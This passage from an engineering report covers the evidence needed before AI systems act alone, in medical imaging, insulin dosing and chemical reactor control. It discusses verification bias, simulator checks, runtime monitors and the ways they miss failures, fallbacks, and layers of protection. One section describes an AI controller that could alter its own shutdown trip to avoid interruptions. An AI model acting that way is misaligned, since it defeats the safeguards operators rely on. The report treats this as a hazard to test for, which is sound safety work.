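In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) examined 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital and got a result for only 63.4%. Staff could not take a picture in 10.5% of cases, and the software rejected the pictures in another 26.1%.

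Much of the difference from the American trial comes from procedure. In that trial, staff retook poor pictures and used eye drops to widen the pupils of about a quarter of the patients. The German researchers allowed neither, because they wanted to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor present. They also used a second camera model for some patients and included people who had already had laser treatment, whom the American trial excluded.

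The patients without a result were over 60 on average, compared with 46 for patients with a result. Of 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no usable set of pictures. The system therefore often gave no result for people who needed a diagnosis, which is safe only if somebody examines them soon.

A medical student's share of unusable pictures fell with practice, from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. Among patients with a result, the software graded the disease as less severe than the eye doctor did in 4.8% of cases and more severe in 41.0%. Grading the disease too low is more dangerous, but grading it too high could fill an eye clinic with people who do not need to be there.

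None of these studies shows whether patients kept their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence on AI for retinal images still comes from accuracy studies.

### DERM and skin cancer

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is closer to this report's imaging system because it clears people of suspected cancer. A family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious mark on the skin, and trained staff photograph it with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM labels the mark benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for. A dermatologist reviews all other cases.

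DERM has a European class III mark, and Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes it as authorised to make decisions on skin cancer without oversight. NICE, which advises the English health service on new technologies, has been more careful. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence, and requires a professional to review the results of patients with black or brown skin.

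NICE relied partly on two studies that compared DERM with specialists. In one, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs. In the other, DERM caught 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for face-to-face examination. Neither study tested for equivalence. Its committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is a much weaker finding than non-inferiority. In the first study, DERM's interval ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so the data are consistent with DERM missing about 15% of cancers.

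NICE's advisers also estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, having a professional check its benign results might raise that to about 98%. These figures match the earlier hospital example, in which removing the doctor multiplied missed cancers by 2.5.

Whether that justifies the reviewer's time is hard to say, because the studies in hospitals disagree. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, followed DERM at two hospital trusts. Several of them worked for Skin Analytics. A dermatologist checked every case that DERM wanted to discharge:

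| DERM version | Cases it wanted to discharge | Cases the reviewer overturned | Cancers found among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older (A) | 1,561 | 583 | 12 |
| Newer (B) | 1,783 | 734 | 0 |

With the newer version, the reviewer sent 734 extra patients to hospital dermatologists, and none was found to have cancer. The review also removed much of the benefit, since at the larger trust version B would have discharged 41% of the cases it assessed, but only 25% were discharged after review.

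In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion, that it may be too early to remove the reviewer. They followed 1,230 lesions at a hospital in north-west England from November 2024. Reviewers checked 311 on which DERM had given a diagnosis and sent 80 of them to a dermatologist. Four that DERM had classified as benign were cancers: three basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and one squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous. The study covers one hospital and a few cancers, but it is independent of the company. In a 2024 reply to critics, Thomas and colleagues themselves acknowledged growing evidence that medical AI can perform worse in real use than in trials.

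DERM does not assess about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway, because they are under a nail, hidden by hair or otherwise unsuitable. A hospital that plans its staffing from the share of assessed cases that DERM discharges will overestimate the staff time saved.

### What NICE still wants to know

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) identifies two gaps in the evidence on DERM that its manufacturer must fill before NICE will recommend routine use. NICE wants to know how DERM affects dermatology services, including appointments, biopsies and time to diagnosis, and wants more data on its accuracy in people with black or brown skin. Hospitals must collect data separately for DERM acting alone and DERM with a reviewer, so that good results with a reviewer aren't used as evidence for DERM acting alone.

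The second gap will be hard to fill. DERM has missed no cancers in the company's data on people with black or brown skin, but those data include very few cancers. Fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancers occur in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. By the zero-failure bound, the company would need 59 cancers in these patients without a miss to show that DERM misses fewer than 5%. At 0.5%, finding 59 would mean following about 12,000 skin cancers. Because 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, that would take about 200,000 referrals. The whole country makes that many in a few months, but no single hospital could collect them in the three years NICE has allowed.

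NICE lists directly comparing the accuracy of DERM and dermatologists working from photographs as useful rather than essential. It considers the existing indirect evidence good. A hospital most concerned about missed cancers could reasonably make that comparison its first priority.

### Verification bias

The DERM studies share a problem, called *verification bias*, that affects almost any system that clears patients. Patients the AI flags go on to have a biopsy or another definitive test, while those it clears go home. If researchers calculate accuracy only from the patients who had the test, they leave out most of the cases the AI missed.

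Suppose the hospital imaging system reads 10,000 scans, and 200 of the patients have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to a doctor | 180 | 1,960 | 2,140 |
| Cleared | 20 | 7,840 | 7,860 |

The system found 180 of the 200 cancers, so its true sensitivity is 90%. If only the patients it passed to a doctor have further tests, the hospital knows of only those 180 cancers, and the sensitivity appears to be 100%. If five of the 20 missed patients return with symptoms within six months, the apparent sensitivity falls to 180 out of 185, or 97%, and the hospital still does not know about the other 15.

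The bias also distorts specificity, but in the opposite direction. Earnshaw and colleagues calculated DERM's accuracy only from lesions with a biopsy result and found a specificity of 21%. Thomas and colleagues accepted a dermatologist's opinion as enough to count a lesion as harmless, and found a specificity of 70% to 73% for the newer version. The versions and hospitals may differ, but much of the gap probably arises because dermatologists rarely biopsy obviously harmless lesions, so a calculation based only on biopsies leaves out the easy cases that DERM gets right.

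Thomas and colleagues partly accounted for missed cancers by recording a miss when a patient came back within six months with cancer in the same lesion, but patients with slow-growing cancers can easily take longer to return. The IDx-DR trial avoided verification bias almost entirely because nearly every participant had the reference test.

A hospital that cannot test everyone can fully test a random sample of the people its system clears, but the sample has to be large. If the hospital tests 1,000 of the 7,860 cleared patients and finds three cancers, it would estimate that the system missed about 24 cancers in all and has a sensitivity of 88%. Because this estimate is based on only three cancers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 69 missed cancers, or a sensitivity of 72% to 97%.

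Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes better use of the tests. The hospital could test half the cleared patients whose scores were close to the cut-off and one in 20 of the rest. Each cancer found in the first group then counts as two and each in the second as 20. The groups have to be chosen well, because a single cancer among the supposedly safe patients adds 20 to the estimate. Some patients will also decline a test they have been told they do not need, and those who accept may differ from those who refuse.

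The other remedy is to look up every cleared patient in a cancer registry after a year or two. NICE suggests England's national registry as a source of data for DERM. Registry checks cost little per patient and don't depend on patients being willing to return, but they are slow, and a panel still has to check whether each tumour was visible on the original images. A hospital should use both methods, because the sample gives an early warning and the registry eventually covers everyone.

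### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. It has a European class IIb mark. The system is attractive because radiologists spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest X-rays that show disease at between 1% and 20%.

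For such a system, the miss rate means little without the share of X-rays it handles alone. In an invented example, the software reads 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them abnormal. At a cautious setting, it might clear 40% of the normal images and 1% of the abnormal ones, so it would report 361 X-rays by itself and miss one abnormality. At a less cautious setting, it might clear 80% of the normal images and 5% of the abnormal ones, so it would report 725 and miss five. A seller could quote the low miss rate of one setting and the high workload saving of the other, so a hospital should ask for both figures from the same test at the same setting.

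*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, another Oxipit product, which helps radiologists read X-rays, on stored images from 1,470 patients. Of the 263 patients with an abnormality, the software labelled 93 as having no findings. About one in 12 of its "no findings" labels was wrong. This miss rate does not apply to ChestLink, because a reading aid can be set less cautiously when a radiologist looks at every image. The same rate would be far too high for software that reports alone.

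An assessor should ask which abnormalities the software misses, because a small scar and a collapsed lung both count as abnormalities. If the reference standard is another radiologist's reading of the same X-ray, that radiologist will miss some of the same abnormalities as the software. Later CT scans or registry data could reveal them.

### Automated insulin delivery

The systems described so far make one decision per patient. Automated insulin delivery controls treatment continuously, which makes it the clinical system most like the reactor controller. A sensor under the skin of a person with type 1 diabetes measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow from an insulin pump without anyone reviewing each dose. Too much insulin can make the person unconscious within hours, and too little for too long leads to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

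Developers have generally tested automated insulin delivery systems first on simulated patients, then on volunteers under close medical supervision, and then on people using them at home. Some home studies compare each participant with their own earlier results. Stronger studies randomly assign people to the automated system or to a pump they adjust themselves. Because insulin wears off within hours, researchers can also have each person use both systems in random order.

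Randomised trials of automated insulin delivery usually take *time in range* as their main outcome. This is the share of the day during which glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, so an improvement of ten percentage points adds 2.4 hours a day. The trials have generally found that automated delivery increases time in range. Time in range is a glucose measurement rather than a patient outcome such as blindness or kidney failure, but doctors have good reason to connect it with those outcomes.

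Rare emergencies are harder to study. If 200 people use a system for six months without a severe episode of low glucose, the zero-failure bound for those 100 years of combined use shows only that such episodes occur fewer than three times per 100 years of use. With a reading every five minutes, the trial contains more than 10 million dosing decisions, but these decisions are far from independent.

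The safety argument therefore depends largely on the built-in limits. A typical device caps the rate of insulin and cuts delivery when it forecasts low glucose. If the sensor signal disappears, the device returns to a preset rate and sounds an alarm. Many devices also rely on the user to announce meals. Most use conventional control mathematics instead of a large trained model. Their good record therefore supports this arrangement of limits and fallbacks, but it provides little evidence about whether a neural network could safely replace the algorithm.

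### Language models and agreement with doctors

A language model that talks to patients and recommends treatment has a much wider task, and researchers need a different way to score it. A common measure is how often the model agrees with a doctor, which is easy to check because the doctor's decision is already on record. But a model with a high agreement rate can still cause serious harm that this measure doesn't reveal.

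Suppose a system and a doctor each assess 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have a dangerous illness that looks like an ordinary one. They agree on the other 990. The doctor misses four of the 10 dangerous illnesses, and the system misses those four and four more. The system misses twice as many as the doctor, yet they agree on 996 patients, or 99.6%. That figure counts the four illnesses they both missed as successes.

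The study's design can raise agreement further. A doctor who reads the system's summary before deciding may follow it, as the experiments on automation bias predict. Leaving out patients who abandoned the conversation excludes the people whose answers the system interpreted least accurately. If doctors can correct the advice before it reaches patients, good outcomes reflect the combined work of doctor and system, not the system's performance alone.

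A better study would have the doctor decide without seeing the system's output, and would then follow all the patients for a fixed period. For urgent care, researchers could count return visits, hospital admissions and deaths within 30 days. For prescription renewals, which Utah has let an AI system handle, they could count harmful drug interactions and patients who ran out of medicine. A panel that does not know whether the doctor or the system made each decision could judge the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

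A clinical trial's result applies only to the version of the system it tested. Developers who want a system to treat patients alone would do best to begin with one narrow task, where researchers can define what counts as a wrong decision before they see any of the system's decisions.

### What the authorised systems have in common

| System | European class | What it does alone | Main evidence | When it cannot decide | How a mistake may come to light |
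|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | IIa | Reports whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy | Prospective accuracy study with a reference test for nearly everyone | Clinic retests or refers the patient | Next screening or eye examination |
| DERM | III | Removes benign lesions from the urgent cancer pathway | Accuracy studies and data from hospitals | Dermatologist assesses the lesion | Patient returns; registry follow-up |
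| ChestLink | IIb | Reports normal chest X-rays | Mainly tests on stored X-rays | Radiologist reads the X-ray | Symptoms persist and a doctor orders another scan |
| Automated insulin delivery | III under current rules | Adjusts insulin every few minutes | Home studies and randomised trials | Returns to a preset rate and sounds an alarm | Glucose alarm, often within minutes |

All four systems do one narrow job, and each can hand off the cases it cannot handle. Their mistakes can also be corrected, at least partly, though the time available to do so ranges from minutes for insulin dosing to a year or more for eye screening. A system's European device class is a poor guide to how independently it acts. IDx-DR has the lowest class of the four, yet it also decides without a doctor reading its images.

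The imaging system in this report has a narrow job and can abstain, but its mistakes are harder to recover from than IDx-DR's. A tumour may spread before the patient has another scan, so the FDA's reasoning for accepting IDx-DR's misses does not apply here. The hospital would at least need a prospective accuracy study with complete follow-up. If the system really clears 10% of cancers, the study would need about 860 cancers for the confidence interval to fall below the 12% limit. Finding that many would take roughly 43,000 patients, or 108 days of scans at 400 a day, followed by two years of follow-up to find out who was wrongly sent home. During the study, doctors can read the cleared scans after the system has recorded its decision, so that no participant depends on the software alone.

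## Industrial trials, operating limits and independent protection

During a clinical study, the imaging system can decide every case while doctors still read the scans. But only one controller at a time can set a reactor's cooling valve, so engineers cannot see the results of the AI's decisions unless they let it control the reactor or a model of it. They can introduce the AI in five stages: replay of recorded data, a simulator, a silent trial, control within narrow limits, and control within wider limits.

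### What replay cannot show

In a replay, engineers feed recorded sensor readings to the controller and note the valve settings it proposes. Replay is inexpensive and exposes obvious errors, such as a proposal to cut cooling while the temperature climbs. But the recorded readings show only how the reactor responded to the operator. If the AI would have opened the cooling valve further, the replay still feeds it the higher temperatures that followed the operator's setting.

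An unstable controller can look sensible when it is tested by replaying logged data. For example, a controller might overcorrect, shifting the temperature each minute by 2.1 times the error it is trying to remove. A reactor that starts 1 degree too hot would be 1.1 degrees too cold after one minute, 1.21 degrees too hot after two, and almost 7 degrees off target after 20. In a replay, the controller would correctly propose more cooling when the logged temperature was too high and less when it was too low. The growing swings would not appear, because the logged temperatures do not respond to its proposals. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score, carries this risk of instability. The National Academies say that it can find highly effective controllers for complex processes, but that relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour.

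If engineers used only the parts of the log in which the operator did what the AI would have done, they would be left with short stretches, mostly from calm periods when there was little to decide. If the operator and the AI agree in 95% of minutes and the disagreements fall at random, they agree throughout a given hour only about 5% of the time, and throughout an eight-hour batch almost never.

### Checking that the simulator is faithful enough

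A simulator responds to the valve, so it can reveal the swing. But the simulated data used to train a system can differ from the conditions it meets in use, a problem the National Academies call *sim-to-real shift*. No simulator is exact, so engineers have to decide beforehand how large an error they will accept, and then measure the actual error.

Engineers can test the simulator by entering the valve and feed settings from recorded batches that were not used to build it, then comparing the simulated temperatures with the real ones. A small average error is not enough, because a simulator may be within half a degree on average and still respond 30 seconds sooner than the real vessel. A controller that depends on this quicker response may make the temperature swing on the real reactor. To measure the real delay, engineers can move the valve by a few percent during steady running and time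 how long the temperature takes to respond. They can also run the plant's present controller in the simulator, where the temperature swings should be about as large and as frequent as on the reactor.

Engineers must subtract any remaining simulator error from the temperature deviation they allow in simulation. The pass mark set earlier requires the temperature to stay within five degrees of target, so if the simulator's peaks were up to two degrees lower than the real ones, the AI should stay within three degrees in the simulator. Engineers should also vary any quantity they do not know exactly, such as how much heat passes through a scaled cooling jacket, and require the AI to pass across the whole range.

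These comparisons cover only conditions under which the plant has already run. The AI may find a way of running the reactor that no operator has tried, and nobody will have checked the simulator under those conditions. Engineers can list the temperatures, flows and rates of change that the AI produces in the simulator and look for them in the plant's records. If they find no match, they can run a supervised experiment under those conditions or bar the AI from them.

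### From live data to live control

A silent trial on live readings exposes the AI to problems that a cleaned archive hides, such as late signals, unsynchronized clocks and missing readings. Because the AI's settings are not applied, engineers learn no more about its effect on the reactor than they do from replay. A plant can add a step in which operators enter the AI's settings by hand. The reactor then responds to the AI's choices, but operators will leave out any that look dangerous, so a good result does not show what would happen if the AI acted alone.

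When the AI first takes control, conventional hardware might hold the valve within five percentage points of the setting the present controller would choose, and limit how fast the valve moves. The AI would run only the steady part of each batch, with engineers standing by. The engineers should log every command the hardware blocks. If the AI runs into the limit a third of the time, the limit is providing part of the control, and engineers learn little from the trial about how the AI would behave without it. A controller that does not register a blocked command may also keep increasing it, then overshoot when the limit no longer applies. The simulator tests therefore need to include the same limits.

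Wider limits let the AI reach states it could not reach before, so a good record within narrow limits is only partial evidence that it will perform well within wider ones. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* reports on an earlier pilot project in which regulators and industry explored two other uses of AI on nuclear sites. It advises operators to assume that existing training data are inadequate when an AI system moves to a new operation or phase, unless they can demonstrate otherwise. The reactor's first start-up under AI control is such a move, even after a year of steady running.

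### Plants where AI already has control

The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR took an AI controller through most of these stages at a plant in Yokkaichi. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Changes in the weather disturb the column, and conventional control did not work for two of its valves, so operators set them by hand.

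Yokogawa (2022) reports that the companies trained the AI by reinforcement learning in a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then ran it on past operating data to check its stability and its response to past problems, and on live data, where they also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators entered the AI's settings by hand before it took over. It then controlled the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. When the AI had been in control for almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, would formally adopt it.

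A larger project followed in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes how several AI agents at the Fadhili gas plant control a unit that uses a chemical called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. The companies introduced the agents in three phases, and Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* says the plant's *interlocks*, conventional safeguards that block unsafe actions, remained intact. The agents control linked equipment, and Adelard expects interactions between different AI systems in the same area to be unpredictable, so the plant needs tests of all the agents running together.

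| | Yokkaichi | Fadhili |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 35 days without a break (840 hours), then most of a year | In operation by October 2025, with a detailed evaluation still under way |
| Limits | Liquid level within 5% of target | Control extended one section at a time |
| Protection and fallback | Existing interlocks and emergency shutdown; staff can stop the AI and return to normal control | Existing interlocks and safety functions of the control system |
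| Results | 40% less steam than under manual control; no problems observed | 10–15% less amine and steam; about 5% less power; fewer manual interventions |
| Who reports the results | Only Yokogawa and the plant's owner | Only Yokogawa and Aramco |

Trade magazines repeat the Fadhili figures, but Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* attributes them to the two companies, so the coverage is not independent confirmation. The figures also measure efficiency rather than safety. If nothing went wrong in the 840 hours at Yokkaichi, the zero-failure bound gives a rough upper limit of one problem every 280 hours, or about 12 days. A full year without a problem would lower that limit to three a year. The longer trial is also more useful because it covered an outdoor temperature range of about 40 degrees, whereas the first 35 days covered only winter.

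The accounts differ on which model produced the record. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after the shutdown, even though the plant had made modifications. The later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Both may be true if the old model would have worked but the companies replaced it anyway. In that case, the 35-day test and most of the year's operation are evidence about different models.

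Two remarks by plant staff in Yokogawa's customer story deserve more attention than the savings. During the 35 days, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. Having to ask delays them, so a plant should give operators the authority to stop the controller without permission. Staff also said that the AI sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of. This may save steam, but a simulator checked only against operators' past actions is least trustworthy when predicting the effects of such moves.

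The AI's task at Yokkaichi was to hold a liquid level steady, and the companies say that poor control there produces off-grade product and wastes steam. Letting AI control a reactor that can run away within minutes requires stronger evidence.

### Three ways to justify the risk

Adelard sets out three claims an operator can make about an AI component: its failure does no harm, other components prevent the harm, or the AI removes more risk than it adds. An operator will normally make different claims for different hazards.

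A claim that failure does no harm requires evidence that every output the AI could produce is safe, alone and in combination with the others. The outputs need limits that the AI cannot change, such as a conventional program that caps the command or a mechanical stop that keeps the valve from closing fully. Suppose the reaction can release at most 500 kilowatts at the highest feed rate the hardware allows, and the lowest permitted flow of cooling water removes 550. No combination of feed rate and water flow that the AI can set will then overheat the reactor. But if scale in the cooling jacket cuts the cooling by a fifth, the water removes only 440 kilowatts and the claim fails, so the evidence has to include regular measurements of the jacket. Adelard warns that an AI with no connection to the safety equipment can still affect safety through people, for example when an operator relies on its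 diagnosis.

If the AI could cause harm and the safety case relies on other components to prevent it, engineers need to list the ways the AI could create each hazard. They then have to show that something independent of the AI detects each one in time and brings the reactor to a safe state. Most of the reactor's safety case depends on this protection, and the evidence for it comes from tests of the monitors, the fallback and the protection layers.

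To show that the AI removes more risk than it adds, the plant must measure both risks in the same unit. Suppose the controller spares five workers a task that gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year. It prevents an average of 0.0005 deaths a year. If it also causes one extra runaway in 1,000 years, and a runaway would kill two people, it adds an average of 0.002 deaths a year, four times as many as it prevents. Adelard adds that the comparison must include the danger of recovering from a failure. A robot that keeps people out of a radioactive area does little to reduce risk if they have to go in every month to retrieve it.

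### Monitors and how they fail

A runtime monitor can track the AI's environment, its internal health or its behaviour. *Environment monitors* check that the AI is within its operating conditions. Fixed limits on each reading are easy to check but miss unusual combinations. For example, feed at 29 °C and cooling water at 24 °C may each be within limits even though no training batch had both. A monitor that learns from data might detect that combination but may miss other changes. The National Academies explain that deep-learning systems represent only the features their training required, so they may not recognise something new if it differs in a way the training data never varied. If every training batch used a catalyst of the same strength, the monitor may not react to a stronger one.

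Adelard suggests limiting the claim to a narrower range of conditions that a monitor can check, or changing the surroundings to suit the AI, for example by installing lights for a camera. Similarly, the reactor's owner could bring all feed to the same temperature before it enters the vessel.

*Health monitors* check for signs of uncertainty inside the model. One method changes the inputs slightly and checks whether the command stays stable, but a controller that is consistently wrong will pass this test. These monitors are usually part of the AI or depend on its output, so the same flaw in the training data can affect both the monitor and the AI.

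*Behaviour monitors* compare the AI's commands, or the state of the reactor, with fixed bounds. A bound on single commands can miss a harmful sequence, such as a valve that closes by 1% every minute. Bounds on the reactor's state avoid this problem, but they have to leave enough time for the fallback to work. Suppose the reactor cannot recover above 95 °C, the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute, and the fallback needs two and a half minutes to take effect. The monitor then has to act by 90 °C. If the AI can make the temperature rise by 4 °C a minute, the monitor has to act by 85 °C, which may rule out the temperatures at which the reactor runs best.

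Engineers can test a monitor as they would test the imaging system, by counting the dangerous cases it misses and the harmless cases in which it acts. They should also measure how long it takes to respond. False triggers add up because the monitor checks so often. A monitor that checks every second and triggers wrongly once in a million checks will interrupt the AI about 32 times a year, while the pass mark set earlier allows at most one handover a month, or 12 a year.

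### Testing the fallback

An AI that saves energy by running close to a limit may hand over to the conventional controller in conditions where that controller has never operated. In the simulator, engineers can interrupt the AI at random moments and record the highest temperature after each handover. By the zero-failure bound, 299 handovers without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 fail. A few dozen handovers on the real reactor, at moments when a failure would do no harm, can confirm that the simulator models the handover accurately.

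The tests should include failures of the AI's computer as well as bad decisions. A frozen computer that keeps repeating its last valid command is harder to notice than a dead one, so engineers can require the AI to send a counter that changes every second, and have conventional hardware take over when the counter stops.

If the fallback is a person, ONR and the Environment Agency recommend that the system first go to a safe state automatically and leave the operator enough time for an informed decision. The operator then does not have to rescue the reactor before deciding what to do next. But the plant has to prove that the state is safe. If the feed continues during full cooling, the reaction can stall, and the unreacted material may react all at once when the vessel warms. The automatic sequence therefore has to stop the feed as well, and engineers need to test it at several points in a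 batch.

After that, timed drills like those described earlier can show whether operators choose the right next step. They are especially important at a plant like Yokkaichi, where returning to normal control means operators who may be out of practice must control two difficult valves again.

### Adding up the protection layers

In *layer of protection analysis*, engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the rate of upsets by the chance that each protection layer fails. The figures below are invented. An upset is a disturbance that will end in a runaway unless something stops it, and an operator who hears an alarm fails to stop it one time in ten.

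| Arrangement | Upsets a year | Alarm response fails | Trip fails | Runaways a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 (10⁻⁴) |
| AI control | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 (10⁻³) |
| AI control, upsets too fast for an operator | 1 | Always | 1 in 100 | 0.01 (10⁻²) |
| AI control with a better trip | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 (10⁻⁴) |

With conventional control, the plant can expect one runaway in 10,000 years, which is within the company's limit of one in 5,000. The AI raises the rate to one in 1,000 years. To return to the present level of safety, the plant needs to cut that rate tenfold. It could install a trip that fails once in 1,000 demands, at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Or it could add another independent layer that fails at most once in ten demands, such as an automatic system that injects a chemical to stop the reaction.

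In theory, cutting the AI's upsets to one in ten years would help just as much, but the evidence would take far longer to collect. The plant would have to run for 30 years without an upset to establish that rate with 95% confidence, and for three years without one to establish even the assumed rate of one a year. Testing the better trip with artificial signals takes under two weeks, although such quick tests do not show how the trip ages between inspections. A plant that wants an AI controller soon should focus on improving the protection.

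The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip read the same thermometer, and that thermometer causes half of the trip's failures. Both layers then fail together because of the thermometer in 1 upset in 200. They can also both fail for separate reasons, which brings the total to about 0.55% of upsets instead of 0.1%. At that rate, the AI-controlled reactor has a runaway about every 180 years.

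If the controller also uses the thermometer, the fault can cause the accident as well as conceal it. A thermometer that sticks at a low reading makes the controller reduce the cooling, and neither the alarm nor the trip activates. If this fault occurred once a century, it would cause one runaway a century, ten times the rate calculated for AI control. The trip therefore needs its own thermometer, preferably of a different type, with its own wiring and power supply. Engineers can check the separation by disabling each shared component in turn and seeing which layers stop working.

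### Keeping the AI away from the safety systems

A computer network can also connect layers that look separate on a drawing. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. It covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The risks it lists include models that drift over time and ways around safety processes.

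An AI that can write to the reactor's control system might also be able to change the temperature at which the trip shuts the reactor down. A controller that had learned to avoid needless shutdowns could do this, and so could an intruder who took over the AI's account. Engineers should try to change the trip's settings from the AI's computer, using every account and connection it has, and every attempt should fail. A physical switch that locks the settings is easier to verify than a software permission.

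According to New Zealand's NCSC in *Joint Guidance*, the guidance also calls for continuous testing of AI models, oversight mechanisms, and incident-response plans that cover AI. The reactor's plan should specify who disconnects the AI after a suspected intrusion, and the plant should rehearse running without the AI. The guidance gives owners and operators of critical infrastructure principles rather than pass marks, so a plant still has to choose its own tests.

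### Assuming that the AI will fail

Participants in the nuclear pilot did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component, and they noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had failed. ONR and the Environment Agency therefore advise users to assume the AI has a failure probability of 1 wherever the consequences could be significant, so the rest of the system has to keep people safe without it.

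The AI controller therefore gets no credit in the protection-layer calculation, but the number of upsets it will cause each year is still unknown. A plant can limit that number by switching the AI off after every upset and restarting it at most once a year. The AI can then cause only about one upset a year, however bad it is. This works only if managers are willing to leave an expensive system idle for months.

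If a plant assumes the AI will fail and sets limits strict enough to make any output safe, the AI may be left with nothing useful to do. Adelard describes the difficulty as finding a boundary within which the system is both safe and effective. At Yokkaichi, hardware that kept the AI close to the operators' habits might have prevented its unfamiliar valve moves, and with them much of the steam saving. A plant should therefore measure the benefit with the final limits in place, since savings in a simulator without limits are weak evidence of what the plant will gain.

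Strengthening the equipment can avoid some of this loss. The pilot included a robot that uses AI to handle radioactive material in a sealed glovebox. The participants' main proposal was to replace the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. The arm could then move freely, and nobody would have to prove that its software always avoids the walls. For a reactor, the equivalent is a vessel and relief system that can survive the worst possible runaway. This is feasible for some new plants, but ONR and the Environment Agency recognise that some controls of this kind would be hard to fit to existing plants.

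Developers can object that the rule treats a carefully tested controller and a careless one alike, and so gives them no reason to improve. ONR and the Environment Agency present it as a cautious approach until better methods of assessing AI exist. The rule is reasonable for the reactor, because conventional layers can provide the protection and engineers know how to test them. It would rule out the hospital's imaging system, because nothing like a trip or relief valve acts after a patient is wrongly discharged, and the hospital has to rely on the software's measured accuracy.

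## Arranging the evidence in a safety case and having it assessed

The hospital now has a hazard list, test results and trial data, and someone has to judge whether they justify letting the imaging system discharge patients on its own. A safety case organises this evidence into a structured argument. ONR expects a safety case to cover each stage of an installation's life, according to *Safety cases*, its guide for nuclear inspectors. The operator owns the case even if a contractor writes it. ONR also expects the people who will use the case to help prepare it, so that it describes how the plant actually runs.

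A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the software clears fewer than 12% of cancers". *Evidence* is a record that bears on the claim, such as the results of a trial. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a trial at one hospital supports a claim about another only if their patients and scanners are similar enough, and the argument has to show that they are.

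### Where safety cases came from

In July 1988, gas escaped and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that its relief valve had been removed for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator produce a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled its major hazards. Regulations made this a legal duty in 1992. Operators of British nuclear sites and large chemical plants already wrote similar documents.

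Cullen wanted operators to identify their own hazards instead of relying on detailed rules, because a platform can comply with every rule and still have a hazard the rule-makers did not foresee. The same reasoning applies to AI, for which few detailed rules exist. In a later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which ONR cites, Cullen said that requiring safety cases should push people to look hard for ways to make accidents less likely.

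### A small case for the imaging system

The top claim might read: "Version 4 of the software can discharge adults referred to this hospital for a routine scan, without a doctor reading the cleared scans, and miss fewer cancers than doctors do now." The results below come from an invented study of 45,000 patients, 900 of whom had cancer.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why it supports the sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
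| 1. A system that meets the pass marks is safe enough for this use | Hazard analysis; dated record of how doctors chose the marks | Every hazard has a pass mark or another safeguard |
| 2. The system meets the accuracy marks | Software cleared 81 of the 900 cancers (9.0%, interval 7.3% to 11.0%) and none of the 450 that all three panel doctors found; the whole new process missed 99, and doctors alone missed 135 | The study used the locked version, the hospital's own scanners and every eligible patient |
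| 3. It declines scans it cannot judge, and a doctor reads them | Software refused 998 of 1,000 unreadable or out-of-scope scans; doctors read all 1,900 scans declined in the study | The 1,000 scans cover every type of bad input on the hazard list |
| 4. Each discharge letter goes to the right patient | 3,000 letters traced without an error | The test used the live booking system |
| 5. The first four claims will stay true | Plans for audits, registry checks and control of changes | Each plan names who can suspend the system, and when |

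A full case would break these down further, with separate claims for each scanner model and age group.

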